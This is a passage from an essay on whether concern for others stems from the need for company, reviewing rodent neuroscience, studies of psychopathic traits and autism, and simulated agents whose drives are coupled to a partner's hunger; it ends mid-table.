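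The two teams' findings also differ in some details. Sun and colleagues found that mice also made these efforts for a time with dead partners, while Cao and colleagues saw them only with living ones. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, females pulled strangers' tongues less than cagemates', while familiarity made no notable difference to males. Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation* describes roughly the opposite pattern in Sun and colleagues' study, where females sometimes tended strangers and the researchers suggested that females might have more empathy than males. It is therefore too early to draw firm conclusions about either the sex difference or the behaviour towards the dead.

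The brain regions differ between studies too. Sun and colleagues found that tending required oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus. In *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, Sun, Wu and Hong found that the medial amygdala detects when another mouse is unresponsive and drives the grooming of its head. Cao and colleagues reduced tongue-pulling by inhibiting a pathway from the thalamus to the nucleus accumbens. These could all be parts of one larger circuit, but no experiment has yet linked them.

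### From caring for pups to caring for adults

The philosopher Patricia Churchland and the psychologist Stephanie Preston have argued that concern for others evolved from parental care. Mammals are born helpless, so natural selection favoured mothers that responded when a pup was cold, hungry or out of the nest. Churchland proposes that the brain systems an animal uses to look after itself expanded to include care for its offspring, and later for its mates, relatives and friends. On this view, moral rules build on a much older capacity to care.

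Preston starts with how rodent mothers retrieve stray pups. A mother that responds to signs of helplessness in her pups may also respond to them in others. Preston therefore expects people to help most readily when they know what to do and the other person is vulnerable and in immediate need. An unconscious mouse partly fits this description because it is as helpless as a pup, though it does not cry.

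The parental care account explains why an animal responds to another's condition, as a parent does to its pup's. The need for company does not explain this, because its drive formula contains only the animal's own contact. The parental care account has also led to proposals for giving artificial systems a kind of maternal instinct.

UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* describes the most direct evidence, a 2026 study in Nature. Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults, and general sociability did not explain the connection. Neurons in the medial preoptic area became active when mice interacted with pups, and when the researchers silenced these neurons, the mice comforted stressed adults less. A pathway from this area to the brain's dopamine system could increase or decrease both behaviours.

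In the silencing experiment, the team selected cells by their response to pups and then tested them with adults, so the result shows more than an overlap in the region the two behaviours use. It gives the parental account good support in mice, but it does not show that every form of helping has this origin, or that a mouse feels the same way about a frightened adult as about a pup.

The evolutionary argument is also incomplete, because nearly all mammalian mothers care for their young, yet meadow voles and most macaques do not console each other. Parental care may provide the mechanisms for concern, but something else must extend that concern to adults. Burkett and colleagues suggest that this happens only under particular social conditions. Prairie voles live in lasting pairs and often help to raise their parents' later litters, so they have more to gain from keeping their companions well.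 With only two vole species to compare, however, any of the many differences between them could be responsible.

### Shared regions and different cells

Before it studied isolation, Catherine Dulac's laboratory traced a circuit for parenting in mice, including neurons in the medial preoptic area that Scientific American described as a command centre. The isolation and reunion neurons are in the same small part of the brain. Because a brain region contains many kinds of cells, this shared location does not show that needing company and caring for others are the same thing.

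Wu and colleagues' recordings from the medial amygdala show that neighbouring cells can respond to different activities. Of 336 neurons in six males, 55 were active when a mouse groomed itself, 39 when it groomed its partner and 87 when it sniffed its partner. If the cells for each activity were a random selection, we would expect about 6.4 to respond to both kinds of grooming (55 × 39 / 336). Ten did, which is not significantly more. We would expect about 14 to respond to both self-grooming and sniffing, but only four did.

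The following table compares the circuits for company with those for comforting and care.

| Region or chemical | Part in the need for company | Part in comforting or care | Are the cells the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medial preoptic area | Contains isolation and reunion neurons | Supports pup care and the grooming of distressed adults | Probably not, but the evidence is indirect |
| Pathway from medial amygdala to preoptic area | Makes company rewarding | Produces grooming of a partner | Possibly, since both groups are inhibitory |
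| Dorsal raphe | Dopamine neurons promote contact after isolation | Serotonin neurons support consolation | No, the cell types differ |
| Oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus | Help build up the social rebound | Are necessary for tending unconscious mice | Unknown |
| Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens | Rises on reunion | Rises during comforting and pup care | Unknown |

In the preoptic area, the cells that Liu and colleagues recorded probably differ from those that UCLA's researchers silenced. The best clue is that the recorded cells, studied in four mice, responded differently to pups than to cagemates, whereas pups activated the cells that were silenced. None of these teams silenced isolation neurons in a mouse with a distressed companion, or tested whether silencing the pup-responsive cells changed how much company a mouse sought after isolation.

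Preoptic cells that respond to amylin, a signal that disappears when female mice live alone, come closer to serving both functions. Fukumitsu and colleagues found that these cells promote contact with adult cagemates in mice. In marmosets, silencing preoptic cells with the same receptor sharply reduced how much the animals carried infants. But the findings come from different species, and carrying an infant is not the same as comforting a distressed adult.

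The pathway from the medial amygdala is another candidate. Hu, Zuo and colleagues trained mice to work for access to another mouse and found that inhibitory neurons in the medial amygdala made the contact more rewarding, through the same connection to the preoptic area that produces grooming. Wu and colleagues' grooming cells are a subset of the region's inhibitory neurons, so the two sets may overlap. If they do, mice might groom a distressed partner partly because contact is rewarding, though that would not explain why they groom it more than a calm one.

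Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied mandarin voles, which also form lasting pairs, in *Dorsal raphe nucleus to anterior cingulate cortex 5-HTergic neural circuit modulates consolation*. Inhibiting serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe reduced both comforting and ordinary sociability. This suggests the two aren't completely separate, but it doesn't show that the voles console others to get company. Serotonin affects many kinds of behaviour, and a vole that approaches others less will also have fewer chances to comfort them.

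Even if a neuron is necessary for both behaviours, they may not share a motive. People use the same muscles to give money and to take it, and some neurons may serve approach or touch in a similarly general way. Similarly, *Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, Griem and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have found no single brain signature of empathy in people, and that the regions involved have several other roles. To infer a motive, we also need to know what makes the animal start and stop, and what it does when it has another way to get what it wants.

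### What oxytocin does and does not show

Oxytocin contributes to so much of this behaviour that it may look like the chemical basis of kindness. It supports consolation in prairie voles and the tending of unconscious mice. *PVN-mPFC OT projections modulate pup-directed pup care or attacking* reports that activating oxytocin neurons in mandarin voles that had never had young encouraged pup care, and delayed attacks by those inclined to kill pups.

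Oxytocin also helps build up the desire for company in isolated mice, but it can make animals avoid each other too. The Scientist's *Mapping the Neural Circuit of Social Avoidance* describes hypothalamic neurons with oxytocin receptors that make mice avoid others after losing a fight. Stimulating these neurons produced avoidance even in mice that had never fought. *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis* (Berendzen, 2023) cites studies in which oxytocin increased people's favouritism towards their own group.

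More oxytocin does not reliably produce more helping either. In *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest*, an oxytocin injection before each of ten daily tests did not significantly change how quickly mice released a restrained cagemate. This is weak evidence about oxytocin in the brain, because little of the injected dose may reach it. The earlier rat experiment provides better evidence, since inhibiting oxytocin neurons did not significantly reduce helping.

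A more modest interpretation is that oxytocin makes social signals matter more, while the situation determines how the animal responds. *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, a critique of the work on unconscious mice, argues that oxytocin may only prompt a mouse to approach and investigate. Once the mouse is near the face of another lying on its back, it could touch the other's mouth without intending to revive it. This explains the voles' behavior less well, because blocking oxytocin did not change their ordinary grooming.

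### Whether comforting relieves the helper

An animal that catches another's distress has a selfish reason to end it. Some of the vole results fit this explanation. Observers behind a barrier had raised corticosterone, while those that could touch and groom their partner did not. Research announced by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) found a similar pattern in mice. Meeting an anaesthetised mouse distressed them, and tending it reduced their stress.

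Neither result shows that the observer acted to relieve its own distress. A calmer partner passes on less distress, so the observer would feel better even if it had acted out of concern. Physical contact may also be soothing in itself. The shocked voles were under stress too, but they did not groom their partners more than usual, so grooming is not simply how a stressed vole calms itself.

*Paraventricular thalamic nucleus plays a critical role in consolation and anxious behaviors* reports that mice groomed cagemates that had undergone surgery. The groomed mice became less anxious, but the mice that groomed them became more anxious. If the grooming mice were trying to relieve their own distress, they did not succeed. They could still have had that motive, though, because an animal can seek relief without getting it, and they might have felt even worse without grooming.

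Cao and colleagues tested 12 mice in an open arena where each could move away from an anaesthetised cagemate in the centre. These mice spent more time in the centre than nine mice that had a toy there instead. A mouse that only wanted to escape an upsetting sight would presumably have kept to the edges, although it could not have escaped the smell.

Comforting may also be rewarding. Researchers at UCLA found that dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens when mice comforted other adults, as it did when they cared for pups. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, describe how distress might turn into care. When a mouse met a cagemate in pain, vasopressin, a close chemical relative of oxytocin, excited neurons in its central amygdala. These neurons contributed to the distress it shared with the cagemate, and their connection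 to the VTA made licking and grooming the cagemate rewarding.

Helping can be rewarding without being selfish. A parent is pleased when a sick child recovers because the parent wanted the child to recover. A parent who cared only about the pleasure would be just as content with a false report of recovery. Nobody has found a way to test for this difference in mice, so the experiments leave open whether a mouse grooms another for the other's sake, for its own relief, or because grooming feels good. But they make it unlikely that mice do it mainly because they lack company.

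### Wanting someone near and caring for them

Parental care needs a parent that responds to its young, but it works better if the young also try to stay close. Oxytocin seems to be involved in both behaviours. Zelmanoff and colleagues (2025) silenced the oxytocin neurons of mouse pups during separation from their mother. This disrupted the pups' calls, both while they were alone and after she returned, but not the rest of their behaviour.

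A pup's calls show that it needs its mother, but they show no concern for her. Similarly, a human baby can be deeply attached to a parent long before it can care whether the parent is tired. The need for closeness and the readiness to care can therefore begin in different individuals, with the need mostly in the infant and the care mostly in the parent.

A lasting bond between adults may need both a desire for company and concern for the other. Two animals that wanted company but did not care about each other might stay together only while it suited them. An animal that was ready to care but did not want company might never get to know another well enough to notice that something was wrong. Prairie voles have both tendencies, and *The Neurobiology Shaping Affective Touch* reports that blocking oxytocin in their reward system prevents both maternal behaviour and the formation of pair bonds.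 On this account, the need for company keeps individuals together, and their concern for each other comes from mechanisms that first evolved for parenting.

Early experience may affect how well animals comfort others. Berendzen cites studies in which people with secure attachments to their parents respond more compassionately to others in need, but their families may also differ in other ways, including their genes. Experiments on mice avoid some of these problems. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* reports that receiving comforting contact when stressed affects how a mouse later grooms others in distress.

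*Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* reports that mice raised together groomed a cagemate more after it had been restrained for 30 minutes. Mice isolated during adolescence were worse at helping as adults, as the developmental link predicts. But they were also worse at telling emotional states apart, so they may have been as ready as other mice to comfort a companion but less able to recognise its distress.

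## People in whom sociability and concern come apart

If people are kind because they need company, those who need little company should care little about others. Researchers cannot remove a person's social need, but they can compare people who already differ in sociability or concern. Psychologists describe people with psychopathic traits as lacking concern, so we can ask whether they also lack the need for company. Some psychologists have described autistic people as having little wish for company, so we can ask whether that is true and whether autistic people care less about others.

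A callous person who wants company would show that wanting company is not enough to make someone kind, and a caring person who has little wish for company would show that it isn't necessary either.

### Callousness and weak pleasure in closeness

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines a lack of empathy, shallow emotions and callous treatment of others with impulsive behaviour. Its traits vary in degree across the population, so researchers can study them with questionnaires. In children, researchers usually measure callous-unemotional traits, such as feeling little guilt or empathy, which raise the risk of serious antisocial behaviour.

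In 2019 the psychologists Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner proposed that children are more likely to develop callous-unemotional traits if they feel little fear and get little pleasure from being close to others. Broussard, Vogel and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning* (2026). Children who feel little fear learn less from punishment or from another child's distress. Those who get little pleasure from closeness start fewer friendly interactions and enjoy them less, so concern has less chance to develop. This second explanation is a version of the developmental link.

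Paz, Perkins and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the sensitivity to threat and affiliative reward (STAR) model*, tested the model using reports from parents and children in a study of 11,878 young people aged 9 to 12. Low affiliation and low sensitivity to threat were each associated with more callous-unemotional traits. But children with low affiliation also had more conduct problems, anxiety and depression, so low affiliation is not specific to callousness.

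A parent who thinks a child is cold may rate the child low on both affection and empathy. Broussard and colleagues reduced this problem by having visiting researchers rate the temperament of 978 American children at five ages between six months and four years. The researchers recorded, among other things, how the children responded to people, how happy they seemed and how they reacted to frightening masks. When the children were seven, their caregivers answered 24 questions about callous-unemotional traits.

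A computer model using all 39 measures of temperament explained only 2 percent of the variation in callous traits among children it had not been trained on. In a separate analysis, children whose affiliation was one standard deviation lower had callousness scores about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Low affiliation did not predict symptoms of conduct disorder or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which suggests a more specific link than Paz and colleagues found. Low fear did not predict callousness.

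Broussard and colleagues call this modest support for the importance of affiliation and advise caution about treating low affiliation or low fear as necessary for callousness. The link may be stronger than their measures showed, because a toddler who ignored the visitor could have been frightened, and the happiness ratings did not separate pleasure in people from pleasure in toys.

Laughing together helps people bond, so a weak wish to join in could mean that someone gets little from company. In *Reduced Laughter Contagion in Boys at Risk for Psychopathy* (2017), O'Nions, Lima and colleagues played recordings of laughter to 93 boys aged 11 to 16. The boys rated from one to seven how much each sound made them feel like "joining in and/or feeling the emotion".

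| Group | Boys | Average rating for genuine laughter |
|---|---|---|
| Typically developing | 31 | 4.15 |
| Disruptive behaviour, few callous-unemotional traits | 30 | 3.54 |
| Disruptive behaviour, many callous-unemotional traits | 32 | 3.26 |

The boys with many callous-unemotional traits scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation below the typically developing boys. In brain scans, their anterior insula, a region associated with the experience of emotion, also responded less to laughter. This weaker response accounted for about 27 percent of the difference in ratings. But the two groups of disruptive boys did not differ significantly in the ratings or the scans, so the effect may not be specific to callousness.

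The rating also combines wanting to join in, which is close to affiliation, with feeling the emotion, which is closer to empathy. A boy could badly want friends and still not find their laughter contagious. O'Nions and colleagues add that a muted response to laughter could be a result of poor relationships as well as a cause.

### Enjoying company without enjoying kindness

Questionnaires that measure enjoyment of company and of kindness separately give less support to the idea that callous people are indifferent to company. Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014), in *Inverted Social Reward*, asked 505 adults, most of them American, about their psychopathic traits and what they enjoyed in social life. One scale measured enjoyment of socialising in groups, such as going to parties, another of being kind and fair, and a third of being cruel or using people. Aldridge-Waddon, Vanova and colleagues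 (2022), in *Scenario-specific aberrations of social reward processing in dimensional schizotypy and psychopathy*, gave similar questionnaires to 154 adults.

The table shows how each kind of enjoyment correlated with the affective side of psychopathy, which includes callousness and lack of empathy.

| What people enjoy | Foulkes and colleagues | Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Socialising in groups | 0.00 | −0.10 (not significant) |
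| Being kind and fair | −0.43 | −0.29 |
| Being cruel or using people | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The correlations with kindness are partly a matter of definition, because if a questionnaire counts people as callous for not caring about others, we would expect them not to enjoy being kind. The zero correlation between callousness and enjoying social gatherings is more informative. With 505 people, its margin of error is about 0.09 in either direction, so callous adults seem to enjoy social gatherings about as much as anyone else. The smaller study is less precise and does not rule out a correlation of about −0.25.

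Enjoying parties is a poor measure of how much someone needs company. People with a more impulsive lifestyle enjoyed socialising slightly more than others, and Foulkes and colleagues suspect that parties appeal to them partly as a chance to take risks or use drugs. Callous people may also want an audience. In a second experiment, with 110 people in Britain, more manipulative participants responded relatively faster for a Facebook "Like" than for money. Company that provides thrills or admiration may not meet the same need as a quiet evening with a friend.

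### Callous people who feel lonely

Feeling lonely is better evidence of a social need than liking parties is. Matlasz (2021), in *Understanding the Association between Loneliness and Callous-Unemotional Traits in Young Adults*, surveyed 482 college students and found that those with more callous-unemotional traits were lonelier, even after allowing for antisocial behaviour. Peer rejection, poor relationships and a weaker sense of connection together accounted for the association. Haas, Becker and colleagues (2017), in *Callous-Unemotional Traits are Uniquely Associated with Poorer Peer Functioning in School-Aged Children*, studied 124 children and found that those with these traits were lonelier and had worse close friendships.

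Callous people may therefore be lonely for the same reasons as anyone else. In a conference poster, *Love for Others Mediates the Relationship between Psychopathy and Loneliness*, Palermo, Dressel and colleagues (2026) suggest that people with psychopathic traits struggle to form close bonds because they feel less love for others. If so, a lack of concern leaves people short of company. This differs from the explanation that a weak need for company leaves them without concern. But associations between questionnaire answers cannot establish which came first.

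The evidence on loneliness is not entirely consistent. *Developing loneliness interventions for people with personality disorders* (2025) reviews research on antagonism, a broader trait that includes callousness and manipulativeness. Antagonism was associated with loneliness among older twins but not in a sample of adolescents. In *Examining psychopathy from an attachment perspective*, Conradi, Boertien and colleagues studied 1,074 undergraduates and found that those with more callous-unemotional traits were less anxious about rejection and abandonment, which may mean they need other people less.

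We also cannot infer how much company someone needs from how lonely they are, because loneliness depends on how much company they get as well. Suppose one person wants four hours of company a day and gets three, while another wants two hours and gets none. If the drive is the square of the shortfall, it is 1 for the first person and 4 for the second, so the second is lonelier despite having a lower set point.

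The surveys therefore suggest that many callous people need social contact, though their need could be weaker than other people's. A better test would isolate callous adults and other adults for the same length of time and compare how much each group came to want company.

### Autism and the wish for company

Autism is a developmental condition that affects about 1 percent of people. It involves differences in social communication, along with repetitive behaviour, strong interests or unusual sensitivity to sights, sounds and other sensations. In 2012 Coralie Chevallier and colleagues proposed that autistic people find social contact less rewarding, and so pay less attention to social cues and make less effort to form and keep relationships. On this theory, a lack of motivation is the main source of their social difficulties.

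In 2019 Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar objected that many autistic people say they want friends and close relationships. Other people may overlook this wish because autistic people express it in unfamiliar ways. For example, someone may avoid eye contact because it is uncomfortable but still want to talk. An autistic person may also prefer time with one friend who shares an interest to small talk in a group.

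Findings on loneliness support the objection. In *The Joy and the Pain of Being Alone*, a review of research on solitude and loneliness in autism, Muris, Deckers and colleagues (2026) report that loneliness is about three to four times as common among autistic people as among other people. If autistic people did not want company, being without it should not make them lonely.

A loneliness questionnaire might mistake contented solitude for loneliness, since it asks partly about how few relationships someone has. To address this, Quadt, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Trying to Reach Out, I'm Trying to Find My People*, followed each item with the question "How much does this upset you?" The 109 autistic adults in the study averaged 55.9 for loneliness and 45.6 for distress about it, compared with 41.6 and 32.5 for the 100 non-autistic adults. At the same level of loneliness, the two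 groups were about equally distressed. The same question would be useful in studies of callous people.

The autistic participants had volunteered for an anxiety treatment trial, so they may have been more distressed than autistic people in general. The study also excluded people with moderate or severe intellectual disability. Its results are good evidence that autistic people as a group are not indifferent to company, though some individuals may want very little of it.

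Two studies by Anne Deckers and colleagues, which Muris and colleagues describe, had more mixed results. In the first, 63 autistic children reported less desire for social interaction than 69 typically developing children. But in a computer task, the autistic children showed a stronger tendency to pull pictures of faces towards themselves rather than push them away. In the second study, 73 autistic children and adolescents again reported less desire for social interaction, but the desire was stronger in older autistic adolescents, who were also lonelier.

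Pulling a picture closer on a screen is very different from wanting a friend, so the computer task does not invalidate what the children said. Some autistic people may have a lower set point for company, meaning that they need less of it than most people but still need some. That would explain why a 15-year-old quoted by Muris and colleagues loved doing things alone but began to feel lonely after three weeks without meeting anyone.

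Autistic people may also avoid company for reasons that have little to do with how much they want it. Noisy places may be painful, and hiding autistic traits to fit in is tiring. Non-autistic people tend to rate autistic people as more awkward and less likeable, and some exclude or bully them. The sociologist Damian Milton calls the two groups' difficulty in understanding each other the "double empathy problem", because both sides contribute to it.

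### Caring about people and reading their minds

Noticing what someone thinks or feels is different from caring about it. An autistic person who doesn't notice that a friend is upset may seem not to care, even if they do. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) tested both noticing and caring in 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Of these, 21 had psychopathic tendencies, 21 were autistic, 23 had conduct problems without many callous-unemotional traits, and 31 formed a comparison group.

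To measure caring, the researchers asked the boys to imagine being aggressive towards another boy, either in retaliation or to get something they wanted. The boys rated how much they would care about various consequences on a scale from one to four. When the aggression was meant to get something, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than the comparison boys about making the victim feel bad. The autistic boys' answers were similar to the comparison boys'.

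To measure mind-reading, the researchers told a story about a boy who hides chocolate without realising that a girl is watching. Participants had to work out where he thinks she will look for it. Every boy with psychopathic tendencies got full marks. The autistic boys averaged 13.2 out of 14, a small but significant difference. They also had more trouble describing the intentions of animated triangles that seemed to trick each other, while the boys with psychopathic tendencies did not differ significantly from the comparison group.

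With 21 autistic boys and 31 comparison boys, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, so it might have missed a moderate difference in caring. The boys also described what they would feel, which may differ from what they would do. But the stories stated how the other person felt, so the autistic boys could show whether they cared without first having to work out those feelings.

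Later studies consistently find that autistic people have difficulty understanding other people's mental states, according to *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (2026). Findings on emotional empathy are mixed, with some studies reporting lower levels in autistic people and others reporting equal or higher levels. Some of the disagreement may come from combining concern for a suffering person with distress at the sight of suffering. The rat experiments have the same ambiguity, because a rat may help its companion for the companion's sake or to calm itself.

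Some autistic people also have psychopathic tendencies. In an earlier study that Jones and colleagues describe, autistic children with these tendencies had trouble with both caring and mind-reading, while other autistic children had trouble only with mind-reading. A lack of concern therefore does not seem to be part of autism itself.

Contagious yawning can be weaker both in autistic people and in people with psychopathic traits, but the causes may differ. *Reduced contagious yawning in psychiatric disorders* (2026) suggests that differences in attention are a more likely explanation in autistic people than in people with psychopathic traits, for whom reduced emotional responsiveness fits better. A person who does not join in when others yawn or laugh may have missed the cue, or may have noticed it and felt nothing.

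### What these differences can establish

Jones and colleagues found that caring about other people is separate from working out what they think. They did not measure how much company the boys wanted, so their results don't show whether caring is also separate from the need for company. To test that, researchers would have to measure social need and concern in the same people.

The surveys of psychopathic traits come closer, but the existence of sociable, callous people does not prove that sociability and concern have separate mechanisms. Suppose a single capacity, scored from 0 to 100, produces both, and people seek company if they score above 30 but feel concern only if they score above 70. Someone who scored 50 would be sociable and callous.

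This single-capacity account predicts that more callous people are, on average, less sociable, but Foulkes and colleagues found no correlation between callousness and enjoying group social life. The account also predicts that no one feels concern without seeking company, because concern requires more of the capacity than sociability does.

Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues' survey contains a hint of the pattern that the account rules out. They also measured schizotypy, a set of personality traits resembling mild features of schizophrenia. People who scored higher on its interpersonal side, which includes social anxiety and having few close friends, enjoyed socialising much less (r = −0.39), but their enjoyment of being kind was not significantly lower (r = −0.10). The evidence is limited because social anxiety can make socialising unpleasant even for someone who badly wants friends, and enjoying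 kindness is only a rough sign of concern.

Judging by Jones and colleagues' results, autistic people have roughly normal concern for others, but the evidence of loneliness suggests that many also need company. If most do, their concern does not show that people can be kind without that need. They would be a more striking example if, as Chevallier and colleagues propose, they had little wish for company. Better evidence would come from people, autistic or not, who are content with very little company and still go out of their way to help when nobody will thank them.

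Even a clear example would not show how the person's concern developed. An adult who now wants little company may have wanted much more as a child, and concern that developed with the help of that desire could have lasted after it faded. Waller and Wagner's model is about childhood, so findings in adults cannot refute it.

In Broussard and colleagues' data, early affiliation appears to have only a weak influence on later callousness. If we treat their result as a simple correlation of −0.14, about 54 or 55 percent of the less affiliative half of children would later be more callous than the typical child, compared with 45 or 46 percent of the more affiliative half. Unless the ratings missed a great deal, most of the difference in callousness between children must have other causes.

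Children spend time with others for reasons besides wanting company. Parents feed and comfort children who rarely ask for attention, and schools put children together whether or not they want to be there. If company in childhood helps concern for others develop, a child with little social need may still get much of that experience.

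## Simulated agents that share food only when another's need is their own

Simulated agents have only the needs a programmer gives them, so researchers can leave one out and see what happens. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) gave agents a need for food but not for company, then looked for conditions in which one agent would feed another. In 2025, they added agents that had to infer how hungry the other was.

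They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a larger numerical reward. The reward was the fall in the agent's drive, as in the formula for hunger.

### One agent with food and one without

The basic task imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. One agent, the possessor, has food, while the other, the partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, an agent at High has a 0.1 probability of falling to Low, where it stays until it gets food. The possessor can eat, which sets its own energy to High, or pass the food, which does the same for the partner. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

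Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor.

| Condition | Observes the partner's energy | Partner's hunger adds to its own drive |
|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes |

The design separates knowing about another's state from being moved by it. In the last two conditions, a coupling term adds part of the partner's drive to the possessor's:

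D = D possessor + w × D partner

Yoshida and Man set w at 0.5, so the partner's hunger counts half as much as the possessor's own.

### What a passed meal is worth

The target probability is 0.95 for the High state and 0.05 for the Low state. An agent's drive is the negative natural logarithm of its current state's target probability, or about 0.05 in the High state and 3.00 in the Low state. Falling from High to Low therefore raises the drive by about 2.94.

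A possessor that is High stays High if it eats. If it passes the food, it has a 0.1 chance of falling to Low, an expected loss of 0.1 × 2.94, or about 0.29. Without the coupling term it gains nothing in return, so it should always eat, even if it can see that its partner is starving.

With the coupling term, moving a partner from Low to High lowers the possessor's own drive by 0.5 × 2.94, or about 1.47. This exceeds the expected loss of 0.29, so the possessor should share. The table gives the value of each action over one step, without the scaling constant β.

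| Possessor | Partner | Value of eating | Value of passing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.29 | 0.15 | Eat |
| High | Low | 0.29 | 1.47 | Pass |
| Low | High | 2.94 | 0.15 | Eat |
| Low | Low | 2.94 | 1.47 | Eat |

If both are Low, the possessor eats first and can feed its partner at the next step. The four choices are the same for any value of w between 0.1 and 1, not only 0.5.

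The trained agents behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times and measured how long both agents survived, up to 2,000 steps. Possessors with no empathy or only cognitive empathy rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short throughout training. When the possessor had affective or full empathy, both agents survived for long periods.

Possessors with only affective empathy could not observe when their partners were hungry, so they passed food often and gave more than the partners needed. By the same one-step calculation, passing is worthwhile once the chance that the partner is already Low exceeds 11 percent, which happens after two steps without food. Possessors with full empathy passed food more selectively, when the partner was Low. Being affected by the partner's hunger made the agents share, and observing it helped them share at the right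 time.

This result is partly built into the design, because reinforcement learning trains an agent to do whatever earns reward, and the coupling term rewards it for feeding a hungry partner. But the result does show that an agent can learn to help without any need for company.

### Agents that can move

Yoshida and Man repeated the comparison in two slightly richer worlds. In one, the possessor moves along a row of five squares, with food at one end and the partner trapped at the other. To help, it has to pick up food, carry it past the point where it could have eaten it, and hand it over. In the other, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and can feed each other. An agent whose energy falls too low cannot move, and occasional accidents drop an agent's energy to that level. Its partner then has about 300 steps to save it. In both worlds, only coupled agents learned to help.

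Uncoupled agents in the field could have had a selfish reason to help each other, since either might be the next to need rescuing. They did not learn to do so, but the training made reciprocal help very hard to discover. Each agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and the training discounted future rewards by 1 percent per step, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1 percent of an immediate one. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future might have learned to help without the coupling term.

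### Reading hunger from an expression

In these experiments, the simulation supplied the partner's exact energy. Animals have to infer how others are doing from their faces, voices and movements, so the 2025 paper gave each agent an outward expression of five numbers. A fixed formula, the same for both agents, generated the expression from the agent's energy. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied this decoder to its partner's expressions.

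In the row of squares, possessors that could read their partners but were not coupled to them kept both agents alive for about 350 steps on average, close to the 333 steps a partner would last if it started at its set point and never ate. With a trained decoder, episodes averaged about 2,150 steps under affective empathy and 2,600 to 2,800 under full empathy.

Unexpectedly, coupled agents with an untrained decoder also did fairly well, averaging between 1,100 and 1,600 steps. Yoshida and Man did not see this in the simpler task, and they suspect it happened here because energy varied continuously. A random decoder may sometimes, by chance, give a higher reading when the partner is hungrier, which would be enough to reward feeding the partner. That would also explain why the results varied so much between runs.

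An agent that relies on expressions could reduce its drive without helping, either by looking away from a hungry partner or by making the partner look content. Yoshida and Man gave their agents neither option. The trapped-rat experiments leave a similar uncertainty. When the simulation supplies the partner's true energy level, the agent with the food can reduce the drive it shares with its partner only by feeding the partner. This makes the agent's behavior, at least, closer to concern.

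### Later tests of knowing and caring

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) rebuilt the food-sharing task with an agent that plans by fixed rules and does not learn. The agent chose the action it predicted would leave it in the best state. Observing the partner's energy did not change its choices, but it shared when the partner's distress added to its own. Cutting this connection, or giving the agent a false signal about the partner, stopped the sharing.

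In Sanyal's one-step task, the agent shared only when the partner's distress counted at least 0.91 times as much as its own, compared with 0.1 in the sum above. The threshold is higher because Sanyal's agent is short of energy and gives up a meal it needs, while Yoshida and Man's possessor is already High and risks only a small chance of hunger. In a version where the agent had to carry food along a corridor, the agent helped its partner when living used little energy, but never rescued it when living used more, however strong the coupling.

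Sanyal acknowledges that without coupling, information about the partner could not affect the agent's score, so the experiment does not rule out that observation could lead to helping. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that shows how it might. The agent's goal was to keep as many actions and future states open as possible. When the states it counted included those of a pet, it gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move around more. The agent had no separate goal of helping, but the pet's options had become part of what it was trying to increase, which is a less obvious form of coupling.

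*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tested the distinction in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Pairs of agents that learned to predict each other but gave no weight to each other's points never both cooperated. When both used the same prediction method and gave the other's points a weight of 0.6, they both cooperated in 95 percent of rounds.

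An agent with this fixed concern was easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defected, it earned nothing while the partner earned 5 points a round. It predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, because it had no way to reduce its concern for a partner that exploited it.

### A need for contact in place of the coupling term

None of these experiments tests whether a need for company would lead agents to help in the same way. We can extend Yoshida and Man's example to illustrate what such a need would do, but this extension is not a published result.

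This version of the model removes the coupling term and gives the possessor a need for contact. Its target probabilities are 0.95 for being in company and 0.05 for being alone, so losing its only companion raises its drive by 2.94. A living partner nearby counts as company whether it is High or Low. A partner that stays Low for ten steps dies, leaving the possessor alone. The table shows what passing food is worth to a High possessor that can observe its partner, given the usual expected loss of 0.29.

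| Partner's situation | Value with coupling | Value with a need for contact |
|---|---|---|
| Has just become Low | 1.47 | 0 |
| Will die unless fed now | At least 1.47 | At least 2.94 |
| Has just become Low and is about to leave unless fed | 1.47 | At least 2.94 |
| Will die, but the possessor has another companion | At least 1.47 | 0 |

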